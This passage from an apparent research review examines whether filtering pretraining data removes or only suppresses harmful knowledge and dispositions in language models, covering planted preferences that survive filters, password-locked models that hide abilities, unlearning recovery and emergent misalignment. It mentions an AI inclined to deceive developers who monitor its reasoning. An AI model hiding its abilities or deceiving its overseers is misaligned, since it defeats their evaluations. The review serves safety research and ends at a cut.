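Similar transfer occurs in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that student models picked up unsafe habits from task records even after researchers had removed the unsafe behavior. The actions left in those records were milder than those in an ordinary model's records, so copying them would have made a student more cautious.

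If the signal sits in a few tokens spread over many documents, deleting whole documents is a poor way to remove it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used gradient-based scores to look for the number sequences that pass on a preference. On OLMo 3 7B, scoring whole sequences barely separated those that carried the preference from those that didn't, except for one animal. Scoring single tokens worked better, but unevenly. This may partly explain why Rosser and Lee got so little from removing whole examples, though the comparison is loose because they studied ordinary habits, not planted preferences.

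Someone could also plant a disposition on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for a person, country or religion in fine-tuning data. The fondness survived a filter targeting it specifically and, in most cases, having another model reword every answer. It also passed between unrelated families of models. The researchers suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects, but they have not identified the patterns. They designed this data to get past filters, so their results don't show how often ordinary data would get past them.

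### Models trained on less toxic text

All of these experiments changed fine-tuning data, and most used answers written by a single other model. Advocates of filtering can fairly object that pretraining is different. Web text comes from millions of people, so no single author's habits run through all of it, and a model at the start of pretraining has no earlier habits for the data to bring out. There is less evidence on whether pretraining filters remove dispositions, and it comes from fairly small models.

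Some of the evidence involves the 1.7-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues used in their test of harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built these models in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They also added 100 billion tokens of new text, made largely by rewriting harmful web pages to put the material in a safer context, as well as dialogues in which harmful requests are refused, lessons on moral questions, and tags that mark unsafe passages. With all these measures combined, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

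O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering alone by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model, both instruction-trained. They fine-tuned each on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 250 new requests. GPT-4o graded each answer on whether the model tried to help and whether the help was any good. Filtering barely protected against the fine-tuning, and it made prompts with examples of compliance more effective.

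A few examples of compliance can't teach a model much about 250 unrelated requests, so the filtered model must already have had most of what it needed to answer them. The filter changed the model's default behavior and, if anything, made that default easier to override. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well here, whereas in biology a little training on the removed papers had undone it.

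Maini and colleagues and another group both noticed that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models less robust to attack, and both suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behavior to resist it. Rathi and Radford describe the same pattern in research on toxic language, where models trained on less toxic text are less toxic but harder to teach to respond well when a user is toxic. This may be because toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can work against.

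That explanation didn't fit the biology results, where filtering had made models more robust. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the explanation to dispositions, since filtering out precise knowledge can leave a model without that knowledge. Rathi and Radford's medical models fit this proposal, since they learned to refuse health questions better than the unfiltered model, despite knowing less medicine.

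The proposal is plausible, but the biology and toxicity experiments differed in model size, type of filter and method of attack, and any of these could explain some of the difference in their results. Many worrying behaviors also combine knowledge with disposition. A model inclined to deceive its developers would be better at it if it knew how they monitor its reasoning, and a filter might remove that knowledge without affecting the inclination. Tice and colleagues suggest continuing to filter out material that provides such knowledge.

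### Less text about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct test of how a pretraining filter affects a disposition. Their filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. It cut harmful choices from 45% to 31% on the main questions and from 40% to 22% on a separate set based on textbooks about AI safety. The remaining text did not fully make up for what the filter removed, so it would be too strong to claim that filtering can't affect dispositions.

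Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well, and mixed them into unfiltered data at about 1% of the total. The resulting model chose the harmful action 9% of the time. The documents covered the same situations as the main questions, which might have made the test too easy, but the rate on the textbook questions was lower, at 6%. Filtering the data as well made little further difference.

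This resembles the Gemini result, in which new answers removed a trait that deletion did not. The good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI in such situations, so the model had little basis for either choosing or rejecting the harmful option.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding documents about AI behaving badly. Harmful choices rose from 45% to 51% on the main questions and did not change on the textbook ones. But after post-training, this model made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Maini and colleagues proposed something similar about toxic text.

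The benefit of the good examples also outlasted post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Further training on unrelated, harmless material did not remove the benefit. But the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrow bad data. Pretraining can evidently give a model a good default that persists in ordinary use but that fine-tuning on bad examples can override.

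These results don't settle whether the filtered model is unable to misbehave. Every question offered two ready-made actions, and the models were too weak to carry out a complicated deception, whatever their tendencies. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per version. But they have released the models, so others could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered ones on the same few examples of an AI misbehaving and see whether the filtered one takes longer to learn the behavior.

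## The case that absence is a matter of cost

With enough further training, someone can teach a model almost anything, including whatever a filter kept out of its data. On a third view, whether a model can do something therefore depends on how much effort a person is prepared to spend, and "suppressed" and "absent" are two ends of a scale. A suppressed behavior comes back with almost no effort, while an absent one takes as much effort to obtain as teaching it to a model whose training data never touched the subject. Most filtered models fall somewhere in between, so the useful measurement is how much effort the behavior takes to obtain.

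Glarou and Jaggi come close to this view. They accept that someone who has a model's parameters can train the missing subject back in, and describe their goal as raising the cost of doing so while keeping the model useful. A developer who thinks this way doesn't need to prove that a model lacks something, but does need a unit for the cost, and the same models can rank differently under different units.

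### Two ways to measure the cost

Both measures in use start from a model's loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high if it gave the actual next token a low probability. Raw losses are hard to interpret. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2.

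One measure converts the filtered model's loss on the removed subject into the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. To estimate that compute, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their loss against the compute used, and interpolated between the points. If the filtered model took compute C to train and an unfiltered model with the same loss needs only C′, the slowdown is C ÷ C′.

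In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, while removing whole medical documents caused one of about 30-fold. Each model's training text was proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the large model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means that it does about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the larger figure seems to be extrapolated below that size and may be no more precise than "thousands".

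The other measure is how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject the filtered model needs before its loss on fresh text of the same kind matches the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford gave each model the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that got it there fastest, as a competent attacker would. Compared with the model unlearned with RMU, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens, the model trained with masking about three times as many, and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering looked substantial by the first measure, but by this one it gave little more protection than RMU, whose effects fine-tuning reverses almost at once.

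The two measures disagree because equivalent compute reflects only how a model performs before tampering. The unlearned model had a high initial loss, so it would have ranked as having the least knowledge, yet it recovered the fastest. Equivalent compute therefore can't show whether a behavior is suppressed or absent, and is more useful for comparing one filter with another.

The results for larger models also conflict. The slowdown from filtering grew with model size, which suggests that filtering has a stronger effect on larger models, but these models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn the subject, which suggests the opposite.

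### What gets past the filter

Relearning may take little training partly because the filter missed some of the material, so the model had already learned part of the subject. Even O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, which caught 98% of the relevant documents, may have let a lot through.

The filter ran over more than 400 million documents and flagged 8.42% of those used in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues report that 44% of what it flagged was relevant. If the same rates held across all that text, the filter missed about 300,000 relevant documents, roughly twelve times the number of papers the team later used to attack its models. The rates come from a labeled test set, and the real number could be much lower. Still, a filter with excellent recall (the share of relevant documents it catches) can leave a model plenty to learn from.

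Glarou and Jaggi had the same problem with medical text. At the setting that best balanced the two kinds of error, their classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the data. They chose a stricter setting that caught 99% of them but discarded a fifth of all the text, and more than half of the discarded documents weren't medical.

Even a perfect document classifier would leave some medical text in the dataset. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's data contained no medical tokens, so someone filtering by document has to keep small amounts of medical text or throw away most of the dataset. That probably explains much of the difference between the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns.

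Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missed documents. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the ability to remove. They left a chosen fraction of the Spanish stories unlabeled so that a filter would miss them. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few of these stories got through.

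They also trained ordinary models on all of the English and increasing amounts of Spanish. With the resulting curve, they could convert any model's loss into the amount of Spanish that would normally produce it. This is a third way to express how much a model has learned, and it suits the idea of a scale because it gives an amount rather than a yes or no.

The researchers used the curve to test an alternative to filtering called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, in this case Spanish. Text labeled as Spanish adjusts only the reserved part, which is erased after training. When the researchers left 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, the remaining model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Under plain filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The unlabeled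 stories had mostly adjusted the reserved part too, apparently because the model was already using it for Spanish.

So how much a model learns from the documents a filter misses depends on the training method as well as the number of documents. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and these models were tiny.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When they dropped the biology articles, the model's loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute, a 20-fold slowdown. When they also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment to catch stray biology, that figure fell only to 4%, while the equivalent compute for those neighboring subjects fell from 93% to 33%.

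Documents that a filter misses may matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research showing that the number of documents an attacker must plant in training data to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models also train on more text, so a filter that misses a fixed percentage lets through more documents. If missed documents affect models as planted ones do, developers will need more accurate filters to keep the same protection. The growing slowdowns that Rathi and Radford measured suggest the opposite, though only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

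### Training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi tried using the discarded documents to make relearning harder. They trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on filtered educational web pages. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to be worse at predicting the text. The ordinary steps in between repaired much of the damage to other subjects. The extra steps added about 2% to the compute.

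They then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers from PubMed until each matched the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The largest models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion tokens in total. The shares in the last column are based on that total.

| Training method, about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens |
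|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| Document filter with gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

The plainly filtered model caught up after about one token of medical text for every 200,000 tokens of pretraining. With gradient ascent, catching up took about one for every 10,000, or twenty times as much text. The papers in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues averaged around 6,000 tokens, so the plainly filtered model needed about 16 papers of that length, and the model with gradient ascent needed about 340.

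An attacker could download either number of medical papers in minutes, but dangerous material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a lack of good data may limit an attacker more than a lack of compute, and note that the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them. They also say that no one understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. Until someone does, it is hard to convert a number of fine-tuning tokens into the money or expertise an attacker would need.

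How encouraging the results look also depends on the unit. Undoing gradient ascent took 0.39 million tokens in the smallest model and 2.09 million in the largest, a more than fivefold increase. But the largest model was pretrained on about nine times as many tokens, so as a share of pretraining the amount fell from 0.017% to 0.010%. (The largest model also received weaker gradient ascent.) For plain filtering, the number of tokens fell slightly and the share fell about twelvefold.

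### Predicting papers and answering questions

These amounts of fine-tuning seem to conflict with the biology results. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, 0.055% of pretraining, and the models still hadn't caught up. The plainly filtered medical model caught up on about a three-thousandth as many tokens. If each filtered model needed a single fixed amount of fine-tuning to catch up, it would be hard to explain why the amounts for these models differ so much.

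But O'Brien and colleagues tested models on factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at that by picking up the papers' style. Glarou and Jaggi's attack used 40,960 tokens per update, so 0.10 million tokens amounts to two or three updates, which is very little training in which to learn a subject.

The choice of target also made improvements in style count for a lot. The target was the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers, which the researchers measured after training that model on educational web pages but without further training on the papers. The filtered model's loss started only 0.21 higher, and its training on the papers could have closed some or all of that gap by teaching it their style.

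Glarou and Jaggi also report a more direct check, for models of up to 521 million parameters. When each fine-tuned filtered model matched the unfiltered one on medical papers, they measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. For the 521-million-parameter filtered model, this loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 higher once the two matched on papers. The smaller filtered models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning had also made the model slightly worse on general questions, so part of the change may be a temporary disturbance. But the small amount of fine-tuning that improved its predictions of medical papers clearly did not improve its answers to medical questions.

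Text prediction doesn't always recover this quickly. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models to restore biology, the two filtered versions needed 85 million and 92 million tokens of biology, around 2% of the amount of text in pretraining, to match the unfiltered model's loss. An unfiltered model that had undergone RMU needed 13 million. One likely reason the filtered models needed so much more text than in the earlier attack is that they had already learned the style of an encyclopedia, so they had to close the gap by learning biology. The attacks also differed in other ways. For example, half of the text in this one was about other subjects.

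The difference between text and questions therefore explains at least part of the conflict with the biology results, but perhaps not all of it. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment were almost seven times larger and had far more pretraining. The training algorithm also matters. With the same filter, the smallest filtered model that Glarou and Jaggi tested needed 0.13 million tokens with one algorithm and 0.27 million with another. Fine-tuning the released biology models and tracking both their loss on papers and their answers to questions could show how much the choice of test matters.

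On the cost view, then, a measurement of the effort needed to elicit a behavior applies only to that behavior, the test used and the method of attack. Much like "this model can't do it", the claim "this model needs 0.10 million tokens" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

### Slow relearning without missing knowledge

The gradient ascent results raise a different problem for anyone who treats a need for many training tokens as evidence of absence. The two filtered models had the same ordinary training data, but one was also trained to get worse at predicting medical documents that the filter had removed. That model had seen more medical text than the other, yet it needed twenty times as many tokens to catch up.

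An advocate of the missing-knowledge explanation could reply that gradient ascent erased whatever the model had learned from documents the filter missed, and that may be partly right. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained with gradient ascent was considerably worse at medical questions than the plainly filtered one. It was still worse at them after a longer attack of 16 million tokens, so the effect goes beyond style.

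Other results are harder to explain by missing knowledge alone. In the smallest models, Glarou and Jaggi found that gradient ascent made relearning harder even when they left the medical documents in the ordinary training data. Timing also made a large difference. For the 521-million-parameter model, gradient ascent during pretraining multiplied the training needed for relearning by 13.5 compared with filtering alone. Applying it to the same documents after pretraining increased the training needed by only about 5%.

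Another comparison shows that a model's loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs. Training algorithms keep running averages of past adjustments and use them to compute the next one. Glarou and Jaggi trained two small models, one in which the ordinary and reversed steps shared these averages and one in which each kind of step had its own. The first model's loss on medical papers was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, and the second's was 0.47 above. Yet both needed between 1.6 and 1.7 times as much fine-tuning as a plainly filtered model. Nearly all of the first model's extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

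Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their method removes more medical knowledge or changes how the model organizes it. If it only changes the organization, the model needs so much retraining because something hinders learning, and it could still hold some of the knowledge. This is a reason for caution about the biology models too, since their slow recovery was the main evidence that they lacked the biology knowledge.

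Someone deciding whether to release a model might not care whether a behavior is absent or suppressed, provided that restoring it takes enough work. But the explanation affects how far a measurement of that work can be trusted. If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it, whatever method they use. If the knowledge is only suppressed, a different method might recover it with much less work, and the researchers' measurement would apply only to the attack they tried.

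## Does fine-tuning reveal a behavior or teach it?

Fine-tuning is the most powerful way to search a model for a hidden behavior, but it can also teach the model that behavior. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without it, and reports that fine-tuning worked best. The researchers knew the abilities were there. With a filtered model, nobody knows, so a good score after fine-tuning could mean either that the model already had the knowledge or that fine-tuning taught it.

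The adversarial fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed a behavior or taught it. The papers they trained on included sources for the test questions, so the filtered models could have learned the answers from those papers. An attacker only wants a model that works, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model had already learned must limit what the fine-tuning can teach, for example by using very few examples or training on unrelated text. The evaluator can also test the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning, or measure how much information the fine-tuning supplied.

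### Why suppressed abilities return quickly

These tests assume that a model recovers a suppressed ability faster than it learns a new one. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024) gives a reason to expect this. It found that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability and usually adds a small change, called a "wrapper", that alters what the model does with the ability's result.

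One experiment took a small network that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number. If that number was three, the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding three, without learning to count the new one.

After this kind of fine-tuning, the old ability is still there under the wrapper. Jain and colleagues could often bring it back by removing a few of the model's weights or neurons, and they could still recover the old answers from its activations with a probe. When they trained the model again on data like its original training data ("reverse fine-tuning"), the ability returned within a few steps. They argue that such a quick return means the earlier fine-tuning never meaningfully changed the ability.

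Most of this evidence comes from small models doing artificial tasks, with some support from models trained on simple children's stories. It fits what happened to the circuit-broken biology models, which recovered after little training. But filtering acts before the model has learned anything, so it doesn't add a wrapper. If a behavior returns quickly in a filtered model, the model more likely learned much of it from documents the filter missed, or from related material.

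### One demonstration or several hundred

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well fine-tuning recovers abilities that a model has been trained to hide. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this "password-locked" model on good answers, without using the password, and measured how much of its hidden performance came back.

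On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the suppressed ability. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability it then showed. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, which Greenblatt and colleagues suggest is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorize. Evaluators of filtered models often rely on multiple-choice tests, which is a problem because they may need enough examples to teach the model something new.

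In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on one subject could also unlock the other, even when each had its own password.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations failed to recover the full ability. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of what they could do with the password. Evaluators of a filtered model may face the same difficulty if they lack good examples of the dangerous work they are testing for.

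Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the coding ability, but did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were almost no correct answers to reward. A filtered model may produce correct answers just as rarely at the start of training.

Another of their experiments is closer to filtering because it hid abilities from the start of training. The researchers trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the models treated half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Models trained this way from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the functions first and were locked later, but they still needed few demonstrations overall.

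Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than those of password-locked models. A password-locked model has been trained to perform well whenever the prompt contains the password, whereas a filtered model has had no such training in whatever it learned from documents the filter missed. Quick recovery under fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that an ability was suppressed, but slow recovery is much weaker evidence that it was absent.

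### Training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on unrelated text limits what the model can learn about the behavior even with a lot of training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, only the circuit-broken ones regained biology knowledge.

Wikipedia contains some biology, but if the circuit-broken models had relearned the subject from it, the filtered models should have improved too. Most of what the circuit-broken models recovered must therefore have been knowledge they already had.

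The filtered models' unchanged scores are harder to interpret. They show that ordinary training did not break a fragile safeguard, but nobody had added one to those models. The models could still have had some biology knowledge that the Wikipedia articles were too unrelated to bring out. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning password-locked models on a subject that was not locked did little to unlock the locked ones, even though the models had those abilities.

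### Testing on facts left out of training

An evaluator can train a model on some facts from the filtered subject and test it on others, so that the training doesn't give away the answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test like this for unlearned models.

They first define what it means to remove a fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's parameters should be the same as if the correct year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Mathematically, the parameters and the answer have zero mutual information, meaning neither helps predict the other.

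This definition is more useful for filtered models than the standard definition of unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean only making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the chosen data. A filtered model was never trained on that data, so it would meet their definition automatically, even if it learned about the subject from other documents.

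No one can search a model's parameters for a fact, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, retraining on some can't teach the model the others, but it may undo whatever was hiding them all. If the model then does well on the facts it wasn't retrained on, its parameters must still have contained them after unlearning.

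They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, retraining it on 628 questions and testing it on 157 others. The questions covered dates of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and dangerous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark with overlapping questions removed. They measured success with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

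For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested. The methods had hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing, so it can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A model that knows nothing will score about 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 60%, that gives a recovery rate of about 42%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before calculating the rate would correct this. The correction would make little difference to a rate near 90%, but it matters when a model recovers very little.

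Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining wasn't teaching the test facts. They invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out people, across several attempts with different settings, was 31.2%. Taking the best of several attempts inflates the score, so this is close to what guessing would produce.

In another check, they taught a model the invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to hide only some of them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if a model hid each one in a different place, because uncovering one wouldn't uncover the others.

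They also found that knowledge learned in fine-tuning can behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining. When they taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Evaluators who use a positive control should therefore prefer a model that learned the hidden facts in pretraining, as a filtered model would have.

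Deeb and Roger did not test filtered models, but their method would suit such models, with the matched unfiltered model taking the place of the original. O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds of model, and the WMDP questions without overlaps are a natural test set. Using scientific papers as the training data would be harder, because WMDP does not list the paper each question came from, so an evaluator couldn't easily leave out the papers that contain the test answers.

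### An example with 200 facts

Suppose a developer has filtered text about volcanoes out of a model's training data. An evaluator writes 200 questions about the years of minor eruptions, each with four nearby years to choose from. Knowing when one volcano erupted doesn't help answer a question about another. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on 100 of the questions and tests it on the other 100.

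The model might improve just by getting used to the quiz format. To check this, the evaluator fine-tunes a second copy on 100 questions about when railway stations opened, then gives it the same eruption test. The evaluator also fine-tunes the matched unfiltered model on the first 100 eruption questions, and that model scores 75% on the test. The table gives some possible scores for the filtered model on the same test.

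| Before fine-tuning | After the railway quiz | After the eruption quiz | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 28% | 29% | No sign that the model knew the dates |
| 26% | 28% | 70% | The model knew most of the dates but was not showing it |
| 26% | 68% | 70% | The model knew most of the dates but was bad at the quiz |
| 26% | 28% | 40% | Unclear |

A model that scores 29% on the test might score 95% on the eruption questions it trained on. An evaluator who looked only at those questions could wrongly conclude that the model knew the dates before fine-tuning. After subtracting 25 points for guessing, a score of 29% is equivalent to 8% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, and a score of 70% is equivalent to 90% of it.

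A large jump after the railway quiz would mean the filtered model's first score was misleading. That seems unlikely for the biology models, since practice with multiple-choice questions barely raised their scores.

A score of 40% is hard to explain by luck, because a model that guesses will rarely get more than 33 of 100 questions right. The filter may have missed articles about some of the eruptions, or the questions may contain a pattern, such as the correct year usually being one of the middle two options. The evaluator could repeat the test with questions written in the same way about made-up eruptions. If the model scores about 40% on those too, it has found a pattern in the questions.

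### Measuring how much the training supplied

Skills such as programming don't divide into independent facts, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. For such skills, an evaluator could measure how much information the model gains from fine-tuning. If the model gains little information but improves a lot, it probably had most of the skill already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, that answer costs one bit. If it gives a probability of one quarter, the answer costs two bits. The less the model expects an answer, the more it costs. Excess description length, or EDL, is:

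EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the model's losses on their answers, each measured just before the model first trains on that example. L is the average loss on an answer in a separate test after training.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has the training answers and sends them to Bob one at a time, and both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The sum in brackets is the number of bits she has to send. Some of those bits would still be needed with the finished model, because it can't predict every answer perfectly. Subtracting n × L removes them and leaves the information the model gained and can use on new questions.

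For example, suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, so encoding each answer takes 2 bits, and both finish at 0.2 bits per answer. The first model gets there after one example, so its answers take 2 bits once and 0.2 bits 99 times, or 21.8 bits in total. At the final rate, all 100 answers would take 20 bits, so its EDL is 21.8 − 20, or 1.8 bits. The second model improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits per answer, so its EDL is 110 − 20, or 90 bits. The models' scores match both before and after training, but the second model gained 50 times as much information from the training.

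Donoway and colleagues also expect the EDL per example to fall from the start as the number of examples grows if the model already has the skill, because there is little left to gain after the first few. If the model is learning something new, the EDL per example may rise first. For instance, if a task depends on 100 equally common concepts, it would take about 519 random examples on average to cover each one at least once, and the model can't do the task well until it has trained on most of them.

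The researchers report that experiments with several families of models support this pattern. In one experiment, they taught models multiplication in a different notation before fine-tuning them on the target task. The models then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and their EDL followed the pattern for an existing skill.

Other work also finds that recovering an ability takes very little information. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, reports that a few bits from one example can be enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform as well takes orders of magnitude more information. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned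 one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, though some of the improvement may have come from learning how to format the answers.

A low EDL doesn't always mean that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues consider training on random answers, where EDL is near zero because the model learns nothing it can use on new questions. EDL would also be near zero if an evaluator took a model that had learned none of 200 independent facts, trained it on 100 of them, and tested it on the other 100. EDL is therefore useful only alongside the model's improvement on the test.

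The result also depends on how the evaluator trains the model. An existing skill could look new if the training settings are poor or if something else slows learning, such as the gradient ascent that Glarou and Jaggi used. EDL also can't easily distinguish a suppressed behavior from one the model lacks but can learn quickly. For example, the models that had learned multiplication in another notation had not learned the exact task, but they knew enough to learn it quickly.

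### Dispositions and emergent misalignment

Dispositions are harder to test because they have no independent facts to hold out. If an evaluator trains a model on 100 rude replies and the model is then rude to 100 new users, the training may have taught it to be rude. O'Brien and colleagues' test of harmful requests has the same weakness, because it used new requests to measure the behavior the model had been trained on.

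Measuring the information in the fine-tuning data doesn't settle whether fine-tuning revealed a behavior or taught it, because a disposition may take very little information to teach. Programming is complicated, so a model that programs well after one example must have already known how. But a model that already knows what rudeness is can easily learn to be rude. If a filtered model becomes rude after a few examples, it might have had a suppressed tendency, or it might have quickly learned a new one.

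Emergent misalignment might seem to avoid this problem, because a model trained on one kind of bad behavior, such as the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's experiment, then shows other kinds.

This could be a case of elicitation. Bad investment advice teaches a model little about other kinds of misconduct, so the model must have learned about those in pretraining, perhaps from stories about villains or accounts of real fraud. The fine-tuning may only push it toward acting like one of those characters. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar process for abilities in general. If a model can already respond to a task in several ways, a single example may be enough to show it which one to use.

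But the fine-tuning could also have taught the model a new disposition. The model saw thousands of examples of an assistant harming someone it should be helping by giving them bad advice. It may have learned the general rule "give harmful answers" when the examples only called for harmful answers about money. Pretraining would have taught it what harm is and how to cause it, but the tendency to cause harm would be new.

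Rosser and Lee's results somewhat support this second explanation. When they used a probe to choose which examples to remove, about 1,400 pieces of bad advice remained, yet the misbehavior rate was below 3%. By contrast, many password-locked models needed only one demonstration. But the remaining data also included about 4,600 harmless conversations, which may have counteracted the bad advice. The number of bad examples also can't fully explain the misbehavior rate, since a different method left about 1,750 of them and the rate was 12%.

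Either explanation could also account for why Tice and colleagues' models were still vulnerable after training on extra stories about well-behaved AI. Their training data also included plenty of text about bad behavior, so fine-tuning could have brought out what they had learned from it, or could equally have taught them something new despite the good examples.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data gives clearer evidence about dispositions, as it did when coding problems brought out other habits in Rosser and Lee's models. An evaluator could fine-tune a filtered model on harmless text and see whether the unwanted disposition appears. Text written by a single other model is a riskier choice, since it might pass on that model's dispositions.

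An evaluator who fine-tunes the filtered model on bad examples could also teach it several invented habits, such as ending every answer with a remark about lighthouses, and count how many examples it needs to learn each one. If the model starts to misbehave after far fewer examples, it probably already had some tendency to do so. If it needs about as many, the fine-tuning may well have taught the misbehavior. In that case, the filter could have removed the tendency but left the model able to relearn it very easily.

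## What failed prompts show

Prompting is the simplest way to search a filtered model for a behavior, but the results are easy to misread. A model may answer correctly because the question's wording reveals the answer or the evaluator's prompt supplies it. It may answer wrongly even if it has learned some of the relevant information, because it can't interpret the format or the scoring is too coarse to detect partial knowledge.

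### Right answers without the knowledge

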